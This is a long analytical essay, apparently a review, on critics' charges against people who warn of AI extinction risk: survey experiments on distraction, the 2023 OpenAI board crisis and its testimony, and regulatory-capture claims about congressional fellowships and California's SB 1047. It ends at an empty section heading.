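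In each experiment, the researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the average difference in ratings between people who read the existential headlines and those who read none.

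| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
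| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

(† Statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.)

The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI capable of immediate harm. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which suggests people thought present harms would matter less. That fall narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051) and did not appear in the larger third study. In the third study, all four groups thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

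*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that Emma Hoes called extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. Any bias she had was probably against the people her findings exonerated.

The experiments are limited because participants read a few headlines once, whereas the public has been hearing about AI doom for years. More importantly, critics were mostly worried about institutions, and surveying the public can't show how newspapers divide their limited space or legislatures their limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are being diverted.

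Critics can cite the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, complained that it focused on doomsday scenarios when AI posed more immediate risks. But to show that the summit did harm, critics would have to name a law or a budget for present harms that lost out because of it. Legislators can evidently work on both immediate and extreme risks, since the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on a month later, restricts biased and intrusive uses of AI and also imposes duties on developers of the most powerful models.

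Not all the signatories saw extinction risk and AI's present harms as competing concerns. Those who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec worried about misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, the environment and the concentration of power. The Center for AI Safety's announcement called it "crucial" to address the harm that AI was already doing. Saying so took little effort, and the center spent its money mainly on other things. Still, there is little evidence that warning about extinction distracts people from present harms, and the evidence about individuals mostly points against it.

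### Whether they express a narrow outlook

Survey data can partly test the third charge. The effective altruists in the survey that Forlini cited were mostly young, white, male and left-leaning. The movement is therefore unrepresentative of humanity, which it often claims to speak for, but its politics don't fit the picture of a reactionary elite, since most members lean the same way as their left-wing critics. The survey figures don't cover wealth, which is concentrated among a few very rich donors. Most members are not rich.

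Narrowness can affect which dangers people notice. Researchers who have never had trouble with a police face-recognition system may easily treat such trouble as minor. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* describes a later open letter on this point, which Gebru and others signed. The signatories complained that technology executives and their publicists had shaped coverage of the risks, while the harm fell disproportionately on the signatories' own communities. This is a good argument for inviting more people into the discussion, but it doesn't show that the people already in it are wrong about extinction.

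Effective altruists are also only some of the people who issued the warnings. The people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed came from five continents, and the signatories of the May statement included people from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. Hinton and Bengio became famous for building neural networks, long before most people had heard of effective altruism.

The TESCREAL theory is right that many of the people who warn about AI and many of those who build it came from the same social circle. The shared house and the OpenAI board seat are examples of these ties. The claim that AGI is too ill-defined to test is also serious, and most safety researchers would agree that nobody knows how to test such a system adequately.

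But the theory groups people who want to stop AGI with people who want to build it as fast as possible. They may share some intellectual ancestors, but they want opposite policies, and the policies are what affect everyone else. The link to eugenics is an even weaker objection to the warnings. An idea's history can explain why someone came to believe it, but it isn't evidence about whether a powerful AI system would obey its makers. Someone who rejects transhumanism and every other item on the list could still worry about losing control of such a system.

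The charge comes closest to scapegoating here, because critics assign people to a group and judge them by it. It is less clear whether the critics gained from doing so. AI ethics researchers compete with safety researchers for attention and grants, but Gebru and colleagues had not caused the harms they described, so they had no blame to shift onto others.

### The charge returns in autumn 2026

Critics made all three complaints again in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon evidently expected the first complaint. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes a note in which he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt."

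Eight days later, Richard Seymour made the accusation anyway in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argued that insiders who talk about extinction mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment, and that the fantasy distracts from the damage AI is already doing. On the same day, Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that stories of rogue AI agents impress investors, and that the greater threat is the companies' effect on the environment. The news site Zeteo paired the piece with an essay by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger is real. The accusation fits Soares poorly, because he sells no AI products and the halt he wants would ruin the companies he is supposedly advertising.

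Talking Points Memo, the political news site founded by Josh Marshall, was less certain about the subject. *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* opens with the writer's admission that the AI safety debate is "quite challenging to make sense of". In October, *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* described the industry's behaviour as uncanny and bizarre, and a follow-up, *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, sensibly presented the problem as one of whom to believe. A reader who distrusts the companies can set aside everyone they pay and still be left with Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with many people who disagree with them.

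In September 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he added that technology companies had cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, so journalists no longer asked how these men knew what they claimed. A BBC interviewer, for example, could only say "Wow" when Hinton called a better than 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable".

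Ball is right that building a system does not make someone good at forecasting its effects, and journalists should ask where such numbers come from. But the article's subheading calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", while Ball also notes that Bostrom and Stephen Hawking were telling it years ago, and neither of them worked in the industry. Doubts about insiders' forecasts also apply to insiders who say that everything will be fine.

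Two other writers were more interested in effective altruism than in AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that the Silicon Valley elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Futrelle thought that its excesses went far beyond doomerism. Both may be right about some donors, and FTX gave them much to criticize. But Gyauch-Lewis's account of Silicon Valley leaves out investors such as David Sacks, a former Trump adviser on AI who, Futrelle reports, has attacked effective altruism for years. It also doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because rich people can adopt a true belief for selfish reasons.

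It is unclear how much harm this criticism has done. Governments took up the warnings in 2023 despite it. By 2026 AI safety advocates had probably lost some allies on the left because of it, though nobody seems to have measured the loss. Many people on the left already distrust technology companies and might otherwise support strict rules for them. The timing was bad, since Trump was calling AI risk a hoax in the same month.

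## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, less than six months after Sam Altman signed the statement on extinction risk, OpenAI's board dismissed him as chief executive. Most of the company's staff then threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. Investors and commentators blamed effective altruism, whose reputation the FTX scandal had already damaged. Later testimony suggests that the board dismissed Altman mainly because several directors and senior executives no longer trusted what he told them.

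### A non-profit in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, its founders had also considered a government project and an ordinary start-up. They saw no feasible way to start a government project, and they rejected the start-up because they did not want a single profit-seeking company to control a superintelligent machine.

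In 2019 OpenAI restructured so that it could take investors' money, but the non-profit's board still governed the whole organization. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* points out that the company's operating agreement put its duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In principle, the board could therefore make a decision that cost investors billions. Microsoft, which invested $10 billion in 2023, had no seat on the board.

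Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of these outsiders owned shares in OpenAI. Other directors had recently left, so four votes were now enough for a majority. Without Altman's or Brockman's vote, a majority required all four remaining directors to agree.

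### The five days

The four signed the dismissal on 16 November and made it public the next day, a Friday. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned from the company.

Altman's allies spent the weekend trying to get him back. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, starting on Sunday evening. The board wrote on Sunday that Altman's lack of transparency had stopped it from supervising the company properly, but again gave no examples. It then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider who had co-founded the streaming site Twitch.

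Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to all OpenAI employees, and more than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The new board kept D'Angelo and added Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

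### How effective altruism got the blame

Vinod Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first venture investor, attacked the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" in an article for *The Information*. He wrote that its misapplication could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also said that fancy titles could give people a false sense that they understood innovation, citing Toner's title as an example.

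Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is an insult for someone who wants to slow technology down.) In *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, Roberts (2023) quoted Armstrong on the Monday and compared Altman's company with Sam Bankman-Fried's. But Roberts conceded it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed to the crisis.

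Others were more confident. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* attributed the dismissal to "a reactionary ideology" that each member of the "coup" seemed to share. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed the effective altruism movement in *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that the chief executive of Cohere, a competitor of OpenAI, criticised the movement's "self righteousness" in a letter to his staff on 22 November.

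These writers had little other evidence because the board would not explain itself. People who cannot explain a harm tend to look for someone to blame, and many readers already knew of effective altruism from FTX.

The claim about the directors was right about two of them. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley also had extensive connections to the movement. The evidence about D'Angelo and Sutskever was weak. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* examined a Semafor article that said D'Angelo had "deep ties" to effective altruism. Semafor's evidence was that he had worked at Facebook with Open Philanthropy funder Dustin Moskovitz, sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, and shared some of the movement's concerns about AI. Toner's name appeared 87 times on the movement's main online forum, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's never. Sutskever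 did think AI could be extremely dangerous, but Alan Turing and others held that view long before effective altruism existed.

OpenAI had made the opposite mistake shortly before the dismissal, when its spokesman told the news site VentureBeat that none of its directors were effective altruists. That was hard to reconcile with Toner's and McCauley's past involvement in the movement.

So two of the four necessary votes came from people with real ties to the movement. The other two came from an OpenAI founder, who had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, and an experienced chief executive.

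### What the witnesses said

Most of what the public knows about the crisis comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, by then a competitor, filed in 2024. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). No court has therefore ruled on whether the directors were right about Altman, but the main participants had to testify under oath.

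The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces part of Sutskever's testimony from 1 October 2025. He said that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for evidence, and that he sent the three of them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

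The memo was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to most of the people it named. Murati had also passed on an allegation from another executive about Altman's previous job at Y Combinator, a start-up incubator. When asked why he had not checked such claims, Sutskever said that it "didn't occur to me". He had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, but denied having learned any facts that changed his view.

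He still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. This makes his accusations against Altman somewhat more credible, since they did not help OpenAI. It is also a reason for caution about his criticisms of the board, which did help the company.

Toner's account was similar. She testified that a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight led to the dismissal, rather than any single event, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. One of her examples was that the board learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. McCauley described repeated crises stemming from Altman's behaviour and a "toxic culture" in which others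 copied his dishonesty, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

Murati is a useful witness because she wanted Altman to stay. She described him telling one person one thing and the next the opposite (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, Khaleej Times, 2026). She called her concerns "completely management related".

Altman denied all this. He testified that he was honest and that there had been misunderstandings, and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

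### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons for firing him. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development, which contradicts the claim that directors fired Altman to slow AI down. It also found that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

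OpenAI had an interest in the finding that the directors didn't dismiss Altman over product safety, since a dismissal for that reason would have worried customers and regulators. Outsiders can't check the finding without the report. But Toner's and Murati's sworn testimony fits it, and the new directors had little reason to protect effective altruists.

### Where safety came into it

Candour and safety are hard to separate completely, because some of the alleged falsehoods were about safety checks. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed models before release. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. Sutskever's memo included the same episode, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through review.

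This was a complaint about honesty, and a director with no interest in existential risk could have made it. A director who thought AI might kill everyone would presumably take a false statement about a safety review more seriously. McCauley testified that the board's doubts about its oversight grew at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". If effective altruism influenced the vote, it probably did so by making dishonesty about safety seem more serious, but that is an inference.

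Critics of the movement have better evidence from just before and after the dismissal. In October 2023 Toner published an academic paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her. He also testified that on the weekend after the dismissal, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about it. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea, and remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

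A board that had just lost its chief executive had good reason to look for help. Sutskever was recalling a few calls nearly two years later, and he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. But Anthropic was a poor choice of rescuer for directors whom people already suspected of favouring it, given the grants and marriages that linked it to Open Philanthropy. OpenAI's lawyer went through those links with Sutskever at the deposition, in the same autumn that OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics became public.

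Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Toner replied, in effect, that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. The remark appalled many people, and Sutskever disagreed with it. It was defensible under OpenAI's legal structure, since the non-profit's duty was to humanity and not to the company's survival, but it was a terrible thing to say to employees whose jobs were at stake.

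### A badly handled dismissal

The directors' critics have a much stronger case when they criticize how the board acted. WilmerHale found that the board had rushed, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

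The directors believed they had a 52-page case against Altman, and they should have told staff at least some of it. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification, and when she didn't get one that satisfied her, she helped bring Altman back. Toner partly blamed Murati, whose complaints had helped start the affair but who would not say so to her own team. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and failed to realise "that she was the wind". The complaint is reasonable, but the board had made its plan depend on Murati without securing her support.

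Many of the people who signed the letter also stood to lose a lot of money if Altman did not return because, according to Obsolete, his dismissal had derailed a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Nobody can say how many signed for that reason, how many out of loyalty to Altman, and how many because they feared for the company.

Some effective altruists were just as critical. A contributor to the *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* thought the movement had given Altman money and credibility without good reason to trust him, then launched a surprise attack on him. The second charge blames the movement for the actions of four directors, two of whom did not belong to it, but the first is a fair criticism of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant.

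Inexperience explained Altman's dismissal better than ideology did, and Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and an early OpenAI investor, offered a similar explanation. He called the dismissal "a failure of board governance", Fortune (2023) reported. On the same day in December, Khosla was still complaining about directors "applying the wrong religion". Both men had invested in OpenAI and were glad to have Altman back, but only Khosla criticised what he thought the directors believed.

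Khosla's version meets all three conditions for scapegoating. It assigned effective altruism more than its share of the blame, it attacked the directors' identity, and it was convenient for an investor because it shifted attention to the directors' beliefs and away from whether the chief executive had lied. Khosla may not have intended this. There is little sign that his version decided the outcome, since the staff letter and Microsoft's offer would have put the board under almost irresistible pressure anyway.

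### The new board and the departures of 2024

In March 2024 the new directors declared full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board. They also added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, the head of the delivery company Instacart. They tightened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These were sensible corporate reforms, but Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the people who replaced the departing directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

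Many safety staff left that year, for different reasons:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned in the spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. He gave up his shares so that he would not have to sign an exit agreement restricting criticism of the company. Altman said that he had not known about the threat to departing employees' shares and was embarrassed by it, according to Fortune (2024).
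- Sutskever left in May. He testified that he had "a big new vision" which suited a new company better, and he founded Safe Superintelligence that year.
- Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in the same week. The team worked on keeping highly capable AI under human control. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic.
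- Campbell left at the end of the year, after OpenAI told her that it was dissolving her team, which studied how to prepare for artificial general intelligence. The company let its members look for other jobs there, but she saw none in which she could do the work she wanted. By then the Superalignment team was gone too.

None of the four gave blame as a reason for leaving, which weakens the case that the departures were revenge for November 2023 or a purge of people with unfashionable beliefs. Leike and Campbell both described a longer shift from research to products, which had begun before the crisis. The most likely connection is that the failed dismissal removed the directors most inclined to resist that shift, though this is an inference. There is some circumstantial support for the idea of a purge. Two days before the dismissal, executives had discussed their worry that the press was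 painting OpenAI as "a bunch of effective altruists", and one wanted more distance from the movement, which the crisis must have made seem more urgent.

### What people concluded about non-profit control

Khosla concluded that the wrong boards can damage companies. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* argued nearly the opposite, that very rich people had stripped a non-profit of its power because they disliked its decision, and noted that Microsoft had gained a non-voting observer's seat on the new board. Both had a point, because the directors used their power carelessly, and the episode showed that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little real power when the staff and the main supplier of computing power can leave with him.

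In 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose instead of putting the mission first. The non-profit kept a stake that OpenAI's lawyer valued at $200 billion during the trial. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, thought the non-profit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. Investors may have wanted the change more because of November 2023, but they had an obvious reason to want it anyway.

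In a May 2024 article in *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley called for government regulation rather than a stronger board, arguing that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself.

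## Washington fellowships, California's SB 1047 and the charge of regulatory capture

When Toner and McCauley called for government regulation, critics had already been arguing for a year that the leading AI companies wanted to be regulated. The critics feared that start-ups and freely released models would disappear, and that Congress would spend its limited attention on the wrong dangers. No disaster had prompted their charge of regulatory capture.

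Two cases help test the charge of regulatory capture: a fellowship programme that put AI specialists into congressional offices, and SB 1047, a Californian bill on which most of the large AI companies took a position.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Critics usually borrow a model from the economist Bruce Yandle. While reviewing proposed regulations for the American government in the 1970s, he noticed that companies did not always object to costly rules and sometimes feared he would remove them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this with the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for such laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they then face no competition from bars. The two groups need not cooperate or even like each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also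 makes money for the bootleggers.

Yandle later called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, though by then other scholars had applied it to subjects as varied as antitrust and trade agreements. It explains who supports a law but not whether Sunday drinking is harmful, and the Baptists may be right that it is.

Applied to AI, the argument has five steps:

1. Campaigners who sincerely fear AI persuade legislators that it needs strict rules.
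2. Following the rules costs a small company about as much as a large one, so the burden on the small one is far heavier.
3. Large companies therefore support the rules or help to write them.
4. Start-ups give up, and so do developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, because they cannot control what users do with them.
5. The large companies face less competition, and the public is hardly any safer.

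The second step fails if a rule exempts small companies, and the third fails if large companies fight the rule.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), applied the model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He cast people who fear extinction as the Baptists and accepted that they were sincere. His bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from a cartel of approved AI companies. He thought bootleggers usually win, and cited the American banking reforms of 2010, after which the biggest banks grew bigger. A month later he said on a podcast that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel", as Fortune (2023) reported.

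Andreessen then reclassified many of the Baptists as bootleggers. Anyone who receives a salary or grants to spread panic about AI is "probably a Bootlegger", he wrote, and AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". This stretches the model too far. A bootlegger profits because the law closes the bars, whereas a safety researcher earns the same salary whether or not start-ups survive. By Andreessen's standard, a Baptist minister with a stipend is also a bootlegger. His argument also comes close to scapegoating, because it condemns a whole profession for being paid, and he had a good deal to gain from discrediting it. a16z (2024) later said it had invested in nearly 100 AI developers.

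Two computer scientists made the charge in October 2023. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and, according to Business Insider, once taught Sam Altman, said that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source models and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", as TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reported. In a post that DailyAI reproduced, Yann LeCun of Meta accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture. He added that Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. His account includes the self-interested companies in Yandle's model but leaves out the sincere advocates.

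LeCun's accusation was ordinary criticism, because he blamed three named people for something they had allegedly done. He also had an interest in the matter, since Meta released its models openly. Meta fits the regulatory capture theory poorly, because it is one of the largest companies in the world and opposed the rules that supposedly suit large companies.

Critics have continued to make the charge of regulatory capture. LeCun repeated it after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had largely carried out, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks made it against Anthropic from the White House in October 2025, and people who talk of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" still make it.

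### The Horizon fellows

The charge of regulatory capture became more specific on 13 October 2023, when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for what became the first group of fellows. Horizon selected and trained specialists and paid them while they worked for the government, an arrangement permitted by the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Congress has few staff who understand technology, so its offices had good reason to accept the fellows.

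Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, for two congressional committees, and at think tanks including RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

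Critics told Politico that the fellowships created a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have policy interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected the fellows' focus on extinction to distract Congress from bias and misinformation. She also thought a licensing system would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties.

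Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue any particular policy, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Senators' offices insisted that the senators made the decisions, and Young's office added that his fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

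The denial about screening was not entirely convincing. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, which is a normal way to recruit but still a form of selection. It also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

Retellings made the programme sound more secret than it was. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", but Politico had found many of the fellows' placements on Horizon's own website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a fairer complaint. He thought that paying fellows through Horizon could hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, and he wanted full disclosure.

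The best evidence of capture concerns licensing. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for research on AI and biological risks. That April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to contacts at another policy network. He asked them to keep it off the public internet and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND said the proposal was a draft and denied that funders influenced its work. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing to Congress, and in September he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Altman had also asked Congress for licensing.

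Anthropic, the AI company with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, is an exception to what looks like a case of bootleggers and Baptists asking for the same law. Its co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners". If Open Philanthropy's grantees were lobbying for Anthropic, they were asking for something that one of its founders did not want. Blumenthal's licensing plan has not become law, so nobody has used it to capture a regulator.

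Later stories added detail but changed little. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Georgetown kept paying the CSET researcher Ben Buchanan while he was on loan to the government, but the government reimbursed the university every month. His salary therefore ultimately came from taxpayers rather than a donor.

Companies soon built a larger lobby of their own. In 2024 Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loose campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, a16z and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent.

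### What SB 1047 required

Levine had argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden large companies and leave start-ups alone. In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which proposed rules of this kind. The state senate passed it 32–1 in May, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), and the Assembly passed an amended version 49–15 in August, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

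The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning, or further training, a covered model, but only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In July 2024, Wiener (2024) wrote that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

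The developer of a covered model had to meet duties at each stage:

- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol and publish it with any sensitive parts removed.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", record the tests and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
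- Every year, it had to send the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision also counted if they did as much harm.

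The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeated violation, but only if the violation had done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing therefore risked a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation.

### The claim that founders could go to jail

Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage companies, organised a letter opposing SB 1047, and more than 130 start-up founders signed it. They warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

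The claim had a basis in the bill's earlier text. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the bill originally required developers to certify their compliance "under penalty of perjury". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, pointed out in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that perjury is punishable by up to four years in prison.

But perjury requires a deliberate lie. Wiener replied to Y Combinator and a16z on 1 July that honest mistakes and wrong predictions about a model were not perjury, and that the bill did not cover start-ups anyway. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agreed, noting that Californian prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false, and that convictions are rare.

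a16z made a better argument in August. Executives would have had to swear to the size of risks that nobody knows how to measure. An honest executive might fear that a prosecutor would later treat a bad guess as a lie, and lawyers would advise listing every conceivable danger, which would make the statements useless. That is a reasonable objection to the drafting. The firm was less persuasive when it argued that the $100 million threshold meant little because many AI start-ups had raised more than that. The threshold applied to the cost of training one model, and a company that can spend $100 million on that can also afford an auditor.

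Legislators removed the perjury clause in August, leaving a civil penalty for lying to the state. Under the earlier text, an executive could in theory have gone to jail for lying about a very expensive model, but no one could have been jailed for failing to foresee misuse.

An objection about open-source models had more substance. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, argued that developers cannot shut down a model once other people have downloaded it. Wiener said the shutdown duty had never covered such models, but Brookings found the wording ambiguous even after an amendment in June. In the final version, the duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. Developers of open models would still have had to take reasonable care, which might have stopped them from releasing a dangerous one.

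### What the companies did

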